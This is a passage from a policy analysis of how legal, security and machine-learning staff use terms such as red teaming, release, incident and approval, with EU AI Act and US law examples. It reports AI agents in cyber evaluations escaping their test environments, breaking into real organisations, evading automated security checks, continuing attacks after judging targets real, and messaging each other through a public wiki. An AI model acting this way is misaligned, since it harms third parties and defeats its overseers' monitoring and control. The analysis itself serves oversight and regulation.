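In October 2024 the Register recommended rejecting the petition. She accepted that the research was important, but concluded that the obstacles to it came from the companies' terms of service and control over their platforms, not from section 1201. An exemption from section 1201 wouldn't require a company to reopen a tester's account.

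The Hacking Policy Council welcomed part of this reasoning. In the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra read the decision as confirming that three common techniques don't violate section 1201 by themselves: using jailbreak prompts, opening a new account after a ban, and getting around limits on the number of requests. They add that someone who breaks encryption to study discrimination still lacks the protection that a security researcher has, and that other laws against hacking may apply to both. The council had supported the petition, so it had an interest in finding something favourable in the rejection, but its reading fits the Register's view that the conduct in the record fell outside section 1201.

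Commentators soon blurred the distinction the petition depended on. IPWatchdog headlined its 2024 article *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, though the petitioners wanted a new exemption because their work might not count as security research. Anyone who read only the headline could have concluded that the government had refused to protect security researchers, when it had just renewed their exemption. In Security Magazine, Casey Ellis, the founder of the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, welcomed the decision as good news for "good-faith security research against LLMs" (large language models).

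The next round is now under way. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Register announced on 28 October 2026 that she intends to recommend renewing every exemption for which she received a renewal petition, except one for repairing medical devices. The Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* includes good-faith security research, so its protection will probably continue until October 2030. Petitions for new or wider exemptions were due by 24 August 2026. The Office has sorted them into ten classes and is taking comments until 22 March 2027.

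In this dispute, a legal protection depended on the word "security", but the word didn't mislead the people making the decision. The supporters themselves pointed out the difference between security and bias, and the Register decided the case on another ground.

### The case for a broad term

Feffer and colleagues say that offering red teaming as the answer to every worry about AI comes close to "security theater", measures that reassure people without protecting them. But they accept that red teaming may be valuable as a "big-tent idea". A strict definition taken from network security would have excluded most of the DEF CON volunteers, some of whom were children with no programming knowledge. CSET thought the competition was a good way to teach the public why AI needs testing. Experts in psychology, sociology and medicine, who might not have answered an invitation to a penetration test,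 have helped Microsoft's team write guidelines for testing how chatbots treat people in distress.

The case for defining red teaming loosely is good when people use the term to recruit testers, but much weaker when they use it as evidence or write it into a legal duty. CSET warned after DEF CON that a testing requirement without a shared definition would be open to almost any interpretation. A company could meet it with a four-week attack on its whole organisation or an afternoon of prompts. When NIST asked for public comments on red teaming, even companies with experience of it wanted clearer guidance.

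The evidence is strong on the first of the three questions for deciding whether to blame a bad decision on vocabulary. The lawyer, the security engineer and the researcher would look for different documents to check whether "the model was red-teamed" is true, and would stop accepting the claim for different reasons. The comments to NIST and the CSET workshop show that many specialists know this, but a customer's lawyer reading a vendor's file has no particular reason to.

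There is very little evidence that a decision has depended on which meaning of red teaming people had in mind. The six exercises in Feffer and colleagues' survey, Microsoft's published cases and the interviews in China include no example of somebody approving or stopping a release because they misunderstood what the red team had tested. The interviewees' managers seem to have understood the results well enough. The boss who wanted the blue team to win was trying to avoid trouble later, and a precise definition of red teaming would not have removed that motive.

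## Testing, release and incident

Engineers often use "test", "release" and "incident" without defining them, but lawyers have to be stricter because each word can trigger or prevent a legal duty. Suppose the company behind the CV-screening tool lets a European employer use a new version on real job applications for two months, free of charge. The engineers call this a beta test, but under the EU AI Act the company has probably placed a product on the market. If the tool then goes down for six hours, the engineers will log an incident, though the outage is almost certainly not a "serious incident" under the Act.

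### What counts as release

In the definitions that the European Commission reproduces, "placing on the market" is the first time a company makes a system or a general-purpose model available in the EU. Making it available means supplying it, whether paid or free, for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. The definition has no exception for a beta or preview.

Under the Act, testing in real-world conditions doesn't count as placing a system on the market if the company meets a list of conditions and uses the trial to collect data and check that the system complies with the Act. A trial run only to get feedback from a friendly customer doesn't qualify, even if the company calls it a test.

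A company can also bring a system under the Act by "putting it into service", which means supplying it directly to its first user or for the company's own use in the EU. This term applies only to systems, so the provider's duties for a general-purpose model, such as the language model inside a chatbot, depend on placing the model on the market.

The AI Act's research exemption is spread over several provisions. Article 2(6), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before it is placed on the market or put into service, except testing in real-world conditions. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. According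 to recital 25, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the exemption covers product-oriented research, so companies preparing a product for sale can benefit as well as universities.

*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns machine learning researchers that these exceptions often don't fit the way they work. Researchers tend to call work "research" because of its purpose, while Article 2(8) depends mainly on timing. A company scientist who puts a model online as a free "research preview" may still consider it research, but the company has probably placed the model on the market.

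### What counts as an incident

Under the AI Act, an incident is "serious" only if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

Security engineers usually use "incident" much more broadly, for any actual or threatened violation of security rules, so an intruder who gets in, looks around and leaves has caused one without damaging anything. If an incident is also a breach of personal data, EU data protection law requires the organisation responsible for the data, often the intruder's victim, to notify the authorities within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

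A machine learning researcher mostly sees a test run that goes wrong as a measurement problem. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) quotes a finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. In one run, a model that was supposed to update a web app took a screenshot of a fake version instead. A researcher would throw out the score or count the run as a failure, and might describe it in the system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's tests, but would find it odd to report it to a regulator.

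The AI Act uses the phrase "serious incident" in two reporting duties, one for high-risk systems and one for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) covers only the first. Under the second, providers must report to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", and the code of practice sets the deadline in days. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), companies that sign the code must also send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

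California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, use the term "critical safety incident" instead. Arnold and Llerena point out that the three laws define it identically, but California and New York set very different deadlines.

| Rule | Event to report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for the most capable models | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity; 5 for a cybersecurity breach |
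| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU data protection law | Breach of personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours |

### Agents that left their tests

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. It had been testing internally how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype could attack computer systems. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block such behaviour and confined the models to an environment without direct internet access. The models got out and took the answers to the test from Hugging Face's production database. OpenAI later found that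 the models had also used a few accounts on other services.

The announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, a Claude model reached the internet and broke into a real organisation's systems, affecting three organisations in total. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they have to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but the environment, supplied by an outside company called Irregular, was connected to the internet. In the most serious case, the model reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data.

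A researcher can treat all this as an evaluation result, in which the interesting finding is how the models differed. The attacks occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Opus 4.7, the oldest model, kept attacking after concluding in its written reasoning that the target was real. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in its reasoning and then dismissed it. An internal research model stopped once it had evidence that the target was real, though Anthropic would have liked it to stop earlier. Anthropic warns against concluding much from three cases that weren't designed as an experiment, and considers them closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure.

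The security staff of the three organisations had to deal with an intrusion, and the 141,000 harmless runs didn't help them. An intrusion like this doesn't fit Lin and colleagues' division between unintended harm and deliberate attacks, because Hugging Face suffered an attack that no person had intended.

Reporting deadlines generally run from the moment a company discovers the incident. Anthropic identified its three cases on Friday 24 July. If they had been reportable under every rule, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on Monday 27 July, the EU code's five days on Wednesday 29 July, and California's fifteen days on 8 August. Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations on the Monday and published its account on Thursday 30 July. But the earliest incidents dated from April, and the two organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything, so no deadline would have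 started if Anthropic hadn't searched.

### Was the Hugging Face breach reportable in America?

Arnold and Llerena, who write for the Institute for Law & AI, doubt that American state laws required OpenAI to report the breach. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage. The fourth requires that a model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must have occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

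The evaluation tested attacks on computer systems and was not designed to bring out deception, so Arnold and Llerena think the condition on the evaluation's purpose is arguably met. They are less sure that the models were deceptive, because they may simply have used every available means to solve the task. They expect the higher risk of catastrophe to be the hardest condition to satisfy, since nobody was hurt and financial damage was limited.

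Evidence published after their July article makes deception easier to argue. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found that the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies. The agents put less effort into avoiding humans. These findings support the first condition but do little to support the last.

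Arnold and Llerena object that the definition requires conclusions that only an investigation could reach. A company has to judge whether an agent was deceptive before it knows whether it must report, although reports are meant to help the authorities find that out. They would also require companies to report unexpected behaviour and safeguard failures before any harm occurs. If models routinely cheat on tests, such a broad rule could overwhelm an agency with reports of discarded runs. Arnold and Llerena would reduce the burden with short initial notices and periodic reports that combine many events, and would ask for full details only in serious cases. Somebody would still have to decide which failed runs to include, and the researchers best placed to do so are used to treating them as bad data.

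### Does the research exemption cover the escapes?

Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, gives the fullest argument that the AI Act doesn't require a report either. Article 2(8) excludes testing before a model reaches the market, and this incident involved an unreleased prototype in an internal evaluation. The duty to report serious incidents applies to providers of models already on the market. Küsters, who works at the Centre for European Policy, considers the gap structural, because companies run their most demanding tests before release. In aviation, by contrast, independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as in ordinary service.

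One weakness in this argument is that the exemption applies to each model separately. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and Arnold and Llerena distinguish it from the unreleased model. If Sol was already on the EU market when the evaluation ran, Article 2(8) would no longer have covered tests of it. The same question arises for each Claude model, whose market status on the day of each run would matter more than the fact that everyone involved regarded the runs as tests.

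*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) provides two more counterarguments, though the memorandum predates the break-outs and treats the question as open. The first is that Article 55 and the code of practice require providers to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including development before it reaches the market. This argument is strongest for a model that the company later sells. OpenAI's statement on 28 July that its prototype was "never intended for public release" may have reassured people who feared that the model would soon be on sale, but it also weakens the argument that the duty applied during development.

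Pistillo's other argument concerns internal deployment, when a company uses a model only internally. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. A company that supplies an AI system for its own use in the EU may have put it into service, which ends the exemption in Article 2(8). Apollo Research, where Pistillo works, reads the exemption as covering only the time before any deployment, internal or external. However, OpenAI's prototype was being evaluated, which isn't obviously "use", and an evaluation run outside Europe may not be use "in the Union". Even if an internal agent counts as a system in service, the duty to report to the AI Office applies to providers of general-purpose models.

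A security engineer might add that the testing took place in real-world conditions, since the agents reached real companies. But the legal definition describes temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to collect data and check compliance. OpenAI and Anthropic both meant to run simulations and lost control of them, so their tests fit the definition badly.

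Even if the exemption applies, it removes only the AI Act's duties. Article 2(8) still requires companies to follow other EU law, such as data protection rules, when they conduct exempt research. Laws against hacking may matter less, because they usually apply only when a person meant to gain access.

The Commission has not accepted that testing is out of its reach. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, and that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told the Act's scientific panel in October that the first such requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models. The requests covered security (including whether models run in environments they can't break out of), outside evaluation, and the monitoring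 of how people use models.

Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic may follow in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On that theory, the Commission would argue that OpenAI should have foreseen the escape, and wouldn't need to prove that the company had missed a reporting deadline. Fines can reach 3% of yearly sales, but the Commission gained the power to impose them only on 2 August, after the break-outs.

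The two sides in this dispute seem to understand each other. Each can state the other's reading of Article 2(8), and each has an interest in its own reading. The companies gain if testing is exempt, and the Commission wants its new powers to reach the most capable models. The ambiguity still looks real. Recital 25 justifies the exemption by the need to protect scientific freedom and innovation, which makes sense as long as a test affects only the people running it.

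### "Misalignment" and "security incident"

In September 2026 outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language wiki since mid-May and had used it to pass messages to one another. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports OpenAI's explanation for not disclosing this. The company regarded the episode as misalignment, similar to examples it had already published, and had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question" for system cards and similar publications. The Hugging Face breach had affected the security of OpenAI and others, so the company followed its usual procedure for security incidents and, by its own account, went public the next day.

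The developer Simon Willison, in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026), called the same episode an "accidental cyberattack". OpenAI sent the European Commission an incident report. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the Commission wouldn't say when it received the report or which obligation OpenAI had filed it under. The agents stole nothing and nobody has shown measurable harm, so neither the five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches nor the fifteen-day deadline for serious harm clearly applied.

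In this case the label affected what was published. OpenAI says it published one event quickly because it was a security incident and didn't publish the other because it was misalignment. It also conceded that neither the company nor the wider field had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, and promised a framework. The earlier published examples support its explanation that it was following a habit.

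But the label was also convenient. Engadget, citing Reuters, reports that the company had known about the wiki for weeks and kept quiet while facing criticism over the Hugging Face breach. Internal messages could show whether habit or convenience explains the label. If the researchers who first saw the wiki posts filed them with earlier examples of misalignment before anyone discussed publicity, habit is more likely. If somebody proposed handling the posts as a security incident and a manager refused, then the company understood both categories and chose the one that would draw less attention.

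### Words that companies choose for themselves

Companies also write some of the definitions that bind them. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a loosely worded sentence in a company's own document can become a legal problem. OpenAI has two such documents. Its *Preparedness Framework* sets out how the company manages severe risks, and its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how its practices match the Californian and European rules. The newer document warns that the older one may define catastrophic risk differently. An engineer who concludes under one framework that a model poses no catastrophic risk may therefore be answering a different question from the lawyer who checks the other. Anyone who compares the two documents can find the difference, but an internal email that mentions only "the framework" would not show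 which definition applies.

In March 2025 Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an "experimental" model, but it published the model card, a short report on a model's testing and limits, only some weeks later. In 2023 it had promised the White House to publish reports on significant new models that it released publicly. Google said it considered the model an experimental release, meant to gather feedback before the full launch. Critics thought that a model anybody could use was a public release, even if Google called it experimental.

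Google's reading wasn't absurd, because engineers commonly distinguish an early version from a finished product. But Google itself chose the label that let it delay keeping its promise, and the public used the model in the meantime. This argument would be harder to make under the AI Act, because its definition of placing on the market covers free supply, whatever the label.

### A misunderstanding with a date

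Two decisions in the break-out cases are closer than these disputes to the kind of error the three questions are meant to find. The first was at OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to agents moving through the network during an evaluation, and those on call judged that they didn't need to stop it. Stopping it might have prevented the breach, and OpenAI has acknowledged that earlier signals could have prevented it.

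A security engineer who found a person moving through the network like this would probably have cut off their access. The word "evaluation" may have made the intrusion look harmless to the staff, or they may have seen exactly what was happening and underestimated how far the agents could get. Concluding that the word was responsible would require notes from that night showing that the staff treated the alert as less serious because it came from a test.

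The second decision, to run the exercises without the usual safeguards, was Anthropic's, and the record of it is clearer. Anthropic assumed that the environment was sealed, and it considers such tests safe only if the environment contains them. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the machines could reach the internet. Anthropic attributes the internet access to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner". On 23 July, the day it found transcripts suggesting that the environment was not sealed, it stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations.

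That meets all three conditions better than any case about risk, robustness or bias, because the two organisations relied on the same arrangement, didn't know that they differed about it, and changed the decision when they found out. However, Anthropic also calls the cause a misconfiguration, which is a different explanation. One team may have used "isolated" to mean no internet and the other to mean no connection to Anthropic's own systems, or both may have meant the same thing and somebody left a setting wrong. The written specification that Anthropic and Irregular agreed for the environment would probably show whether the wording caused the fault. The fault also arose between two groups of testing specialists, not between lawyers and engineers.

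## Approval and acceptable risk in company reviews

Anthropic and Irregular could have discovered their misunderstanding by trying to open a web page from inside the test environment. There is no similar test of whether people mean the same thing by "approved for release". Several people make that judgement together, usually in a launch review, and each is responsible for only part of it.

### What a signature asserts

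A sign-off is a recorded statement from one department, such as legal or security, that it is content for a decision to go ahead. Suppose the company behind the CV-screening tool asks three people to sign off a new version. They sign the same form, but each means something different by signing.

| Function | What the sign-off asserts | What the person takes for granted | What would make them withdraw it |
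|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | The lawyer foresees no unlawful act | The tool works as the engineers described it | A fact missing from the description, or a new law |
| Security | No known vulnerability remains that nobody has accepted | The threat model lists the right attackers | A working attack that the company hasn't accepted |
| Machine learning | The metrics are above the agreed thresholds | New applicants resemble the test data | A lower score on newer data |

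Security engineers seldom claim that a product has no vulnerabilities. If a fix would cost too much or break something else, a manager with enough authority can sign a risk acceptance, which describes the flaw, explains why it is being left in place and usually sets a date to review it. The tool could therefore have a dozen known flaws and still have a valid security sign-off. The researcher's team may have chosen the 75% threshold because customers complained about anything lower, or because the previous version scored 76%.

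"Approved" can mean that a reviewer favours the release, found no reason to stop it, or was only told about it. A form with a single tick box records all three the same way.

Reviewers get many of their assumptions from colleagues. The lawyer relies on the engineers' description of the product, and the researcher relies on the sales team's account of who will use it. If the shared product description doesn't mention that customers can switch off human review, all three reviewers could sign in good faith, but the third signature would add little assurance to the first because they all relied on the same incomplete description.

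### Acceptable risk in Article 9

Article 9 of the EU AI Act sets an order for dealing with risks in high-risk systems. The provider first removes or reduces each risk through design, as far as technically feasible. It then adds controls for the risks it can't remove, and gives employers and other users the information and training they need. The provider only has to deal with risks that it can reasonably reduce in one of these ways.

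The Act requires both the residual risk from each hazard and "the overall residual risk" of the system to be judged acceptable. The overall judgment is needed because risks that are acceptable individually can be unacceptable together.

A simple calculation shows why they may not. Suppose the company won't release a product with more than a 5% chance of causing serious harm within a year. The lawyer, the security engineer and the researcher each find a 2% chance of serious harm in their own area, and each approves. If the three kinds of harm are independent, the chance of at least one is:

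1 − (1 − 0.02)³ ≈ 5.9%

Each of the three approvals is correct by its own standard, but the product still fails the company's test. In practice the problem is usually worse, because the three percentages may not measure the same sort of thing, as happens in the likelihood column of a risk register. If the researcher's 2% is an error rate, a tool that screens 10,000 applications will make about 200 mistakes, so the company can't use that figure in the formula as a 2% chance that something will go wrong.

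A safeguard against one risk can also increase another. A filter that looks for hidden text reduces security risk, but it may raise legal risk if its false alarms fall mostly on one ethnic group. Article 9 requires providers to consider such interactions, but nobody is responsible for doing so when the form has three separate boxes. Other hazards aren't on any expert's list. For example, the recruiters may stop reading the applications that the tool rejects, which isn't unlawful in itself, isn't an attack and doesn't change the test score.

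Other fields make someone specific responsible for the overall judgement. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, requires the manufacturer to evaluate the overall residual risk after dealing with the individual risks, and to weigh it against the benefits of using the device. Top management must set the policy on what counts as acceptable risk. In US federal agencies, a senior official signs a statement accepting the risk of operating a computer system, and may not delegate that signature. Article 9 doesn't name an equivalent person. If a company only collects three signatures, each person who signs may think somebody else has made the overall judgement.

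### Meta's chatbot rules

In August 2025 the Reuters journalist Jeff Horwitz reported on an internal Meta document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". According to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which republished the findings, it ran to more than 200 pages and defined the chatbot behaviour that staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's AI products. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it. It permitted chatbots, among other things, to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual".

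Under the rules, a chatbot could comment on a child's attractiveness, but not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. It could not use hate speech, but an exception allowed it to write a paragraph arguing that black people are less intelligent than white people. It could invent a story that a living member of the British royal family had a sexually transmitted infection, as long as it added that the story was untrue.

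The document used "acceptable" for the lowest standard that the people training the model should tolerate, and warned that acceptable answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". Trainers need such a line to tell a mediocre answer from a forbidden one. But a contractor who marks an answer as acceptable has decided only that it breaks no rule. In Article 9, "acceptable" describes harm that remains after the company has done what it can to prevent it. A company can classify an answer as acceptable in its rulebook without anybody asking how many children will receive it, or what might happen to them afterwards.

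The approvers may therefore have signed for different reasons. A lawyer could have meant that nothing in the rules was clearly illegal, while an engineer could have meant that contractors could apply them consistently. To an outsider, the signatures looked like the company's considered view that these conversations were all right. Meta also had years of experience moderating its users' posts, where "acceptable" means roughly that the company will leave a post up. Evelyn Douek, who studies platforms' regulation of speech at Stanford Law School, told Reuters that allowing a user to post troubling material differs from producing it. If Meta's staff applied the older meaning to the company's own chatbots, calling a chatbot's reply acceptable would have committed the company to much more than they were used to. This is conjecture, since the published accounts don't include what any of the approvers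 checked.

The wording of the rules is evidence against a misunderstanding. They included samples of allowed and prohibited sentences about children and set a separate limit for those under 13, so reviewers could see what was allowed without a definition of "acceptable". Reviewers who read the rules and signed had accepted them. If any signed without reading them, their approval meant less than it appeared to, but that is a fault in the review rather than a disagreement about a word.

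Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, and removed the examples in question only after Reuters had sent questions. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the examples were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that such conversations should never have been allowed. He said Meta's policies prohibited sexual content involving minors, but admitted that the company had enforced them inconsistently. Meta hadn't revised other passages that Reuters had pointed out, and it declined to release the revised document.

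Stone didn't explain in his reply how erroneous examples got through an approval by several departments. US senator Edward Markey (2025) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to ask how Meta had produced and approved the document, who approved new examples, and whether red teamers used it. The question about examples is the most useful because, if staff could add them after the sign-off, the departments had approved an earlier and perhaps harmless text. If the examples were already there, the approvers had either agreed to them or missed them. Markey also took the rules as proof that Meta has no regard for child safety. A company may well have commercial reasons to permit more, since people spend longer with a chatbot that refuses less, but neither account quotes anyone at Meta giving that reason for these passages.

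The published list of approvers includes no specialist in child protection, though it may be incomplete. If none took part, each department could have done its job properly and the review would still have lacked the judgement it most needed.

### "Legal says it doesn't need review"

A trial in Oakland, California, in May 2026 revealed a different problem with approvals. Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, had sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over OpenAI's change from a nonprofit to a for-profit business. On 6 May the court played recorded testimony by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, partly about the deployment safety board, an internal body that reviews new models before release.

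Peters (2026) reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* that, according to Murati's testimony, Altman told her the legal department had determined that a new GPT model didn't need to go through the board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "No". She had checked with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and his account didn't match Altman's. As a precaution, she had the board review the model.

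Murati testified under oath that Altman had told her something untrue about what the lawyers had decided. She did not testify that they had understood "review" or "need" differently.

Altman testified on 12 May. The Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026) quotes him as saying "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" and reports that he admitted to the occasional lie. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, he also spoke of "misunderstandings" when discussing his brief dismissal in 2023 and denied trying to deceive OpenAI's board. Neither account includes an answer from him to the claim about the legal department. OpenAI argued that Musk, who owns a rival AI company, was trying to harm a competitor.

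On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and it did not rule on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). There is also reason for some caution about Murati's account, because she runs a competitor of OpenAI. But she told the court that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023 (The Standard, *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*), which makes a simple grudge less likely.

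Even if Altman had quoted the lawyers accurately, a legal department can say whether a law, contract or company rule requires anyone to send a model to the safety board, but not whether the model is safe enough to release. Yet "Legal says it doesn't need to go to the board" can easily become "Legal has cleared it", and then "It's cleared". With each retelling, the lawyers seem to have answered a broader question than they were asked. The engineers then skip the safety review, and the register shows an approval from a department that never looked at the model's behaviour.

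Murati asked the lawyer directly, and then had the board do the review anyway. This works whether the person passing on the message is lying, careless or confused. A company can build the same habit into its forms by recording the question each department answered. "Legal: no contract requires a board review" is harder to mistake for a finding about safety than "Legal: approved".

*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a newsletter article, describes a similar, earlier episode at OpenAI. In winter 2022, Altman told the directors that a safety committee shared with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. The directors had not taken part in the committee's work, so they depended on someone else's report of it. Reading the committee's minutes would have helped them more than any definition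 of "approved".

Review by a safety board doesn't guarantee safety either. Toner testified at the trial that the safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, The Verge's running coverage. She compared making AI models to alchemy, because nobody has a settled way of testing whether they are safe. Even without such a test, a board can still ask questions that the legal department wouldn't.

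### What people put in writing

Reviews depend on documents, and engineers and lawyers want different things from them. Engineers write reports to learn from failures. A good report sets out what happened, what people knew at each point and what to change, and many teams leave out blame so that colleagues will be frank. A lawyer in the United States who reads the same report knows that an opponent may one day demand it through discovery, the stage before a civil trial when each side must hand over relevant documents, including emails and chat messages. The sentence "We knew in March that the filter missed half of these" helps an engineer repair the filter and an injured customer prove that the company knew.

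The main exception is attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients made to get or give legal advice. A related rule protects material that a party prepares because it expects a lawsuit. Neither rule protects the underlying facts, and a report that the company would have written anyway for business reasons usually gets no protection.

For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than sixty people about how these rules affect computer security, including lawyers, insurers and the forensic investigators who find out how an intruder got in. Lawyers now often direct a company's response to a breach, largely because their involvement may keep the findings confidential. The interviews showed that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements, limited their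 direct contact with the client's staff, and restricted which employees could read the conclusions. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods conclude that this may weaken security in the long run, because the people who run the network don't learn how it failed.

The lawyers' caution has a basis in court decisions. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to hand over an investigators' report on a large data breach, partly because the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without a lawsuit. A shared glossary wouldn't settle this disagreement, because lawyers and engineers already understand each other well enough. Engineers want the lesson written down, and lawyers don't want opponents in court to have it.

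Legal caution can create the differences in vocabulary that people later blame for a failure. In 2014 the US road safety regulator released an internal General Motors presentation from 2008 that listed words for employees to avoid in writing. The suggested replacements were "issue", "condition" or "matter" for "problem", and "does not perform to design" for "defect". An engineer who followed this advice would make a serious fault look minor in the file. A colleague from another department could then honestly misread it, although the wording was deliberate.

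The evidence on AI test reports is much thinner, with no obvious counterpart to the sixty interviews, but some companies seem to behave in similar ways. Several auditors in New York City had clients who paid for a bias audit and kept it private, and some companies require the outsiders who test their safeguards to sign non-disclosure agreements. American rules of privilege also apply to AI, so a company's lawyers have similar reasons to take charge of an investigation after a chatbot injures somebody.

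Privilege is hard to claim for routine testing, because companies test models before anyone has been hurt and would do so even if they expected no lawsuit. European law also limits secrecy. Under Annex IV of the AI Act, the technical file for a high-risk system must include test logs and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible, and the authorities can ask to see it. The EU's Court of Justice also held in *Akzo Nobel* (2010) that, in the European Commission's competition investigations, privilege doesn't cover a company's exchanges with its in-house lawyers. It is not yet settled whether that will apply to investigations of AI companies.

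The record will most likely be split, with routine scores in the ordinary file and the investigation of a bad failure in the lawyers' file. This would make a launch review harder to interpret. If the ordinary file for the CV-screening tool contains nothing about hidden text, the reviewer can't tell whether nobody tested for it or somebody did and the lawyers took charge of the results. A note in the file saying that a privileged report exists and who may read it would resolve this without disclosing the report's contents.

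### Studies of people who work across departments

Court cases and leaks show the reviews that went wrong, so research on ordinary collaboration is a better guide to how often vocabulary is the obstacle. Most of that research, though, relies on people's descriptions of their own work.

Wesley Deng and colleagues held interviews and design workshops with 23 practitioners from 17 companies for *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry Practice* (2023). The study predates the AI Act and the rapid spread of generative AI through companies, so it reflects earlier practice. Participants reported friction over what fairness meant, how it applied to a particular product and how to measure it. Some did what Deng and colleagues call bridging work, explaining the issue to each role in terms familiar to that role. Later prototypes such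 as AI LEGO are meant to make this work easier.

The participants also worked around a lack of money and support. Where their companies gave them little reason to work on fairness, they attached it to a process that was already required, such as a privacy assessment, or expressed it in numbers, which their colleagues respected. Deng and colleagues call this piggybacking, and some participants worried that it compromised the work. They also said much of the effort went unrecognised.

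The study supports both explanations, misunderstanding and incentives, but incentives seem to matter more. People who had already learned to translate between roles still had to use a privacy review to get fairness onto the agenda. If misunderstanding had been the main obstacle, their ability to translate should have been enough. The participants probably cared about fairness more than most of their colleagues, since they took part in a workshop about it, and the study includes only their accounts.

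Wang, Irion and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality*, analysed complete survey responses from 185 people in 24 EU countries who helped to build machine learning products, in roles from labelling data to general management. Recruitment began in November 2024. In one part of the survey, respondents reported which legal aspects of handling personal data, such as managing consent, they knew about and which they felt responsible for.

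| | Works with legal teams | Doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Aspects the person knew (average) | 3.81 | 1.94 |
| Aspects the person felt responsible for (average) | 2.40 | 1.26 |

Wang and colleagues call the collaboration "transformative" and suggest that it provides a shared vocabulary. The survey shows an association but can't establish causation. Lawyers are likely to spend their time with the staff who already handle the most heavily regulated data. Results also varied by industry. Respondents in healthcare averaged 4.5 aspects and those in manufacturing 1.8, a wider gap than between people who worked with lawyers and those who didn't. Big companies, which can afford more lawyers, were over-represented too.

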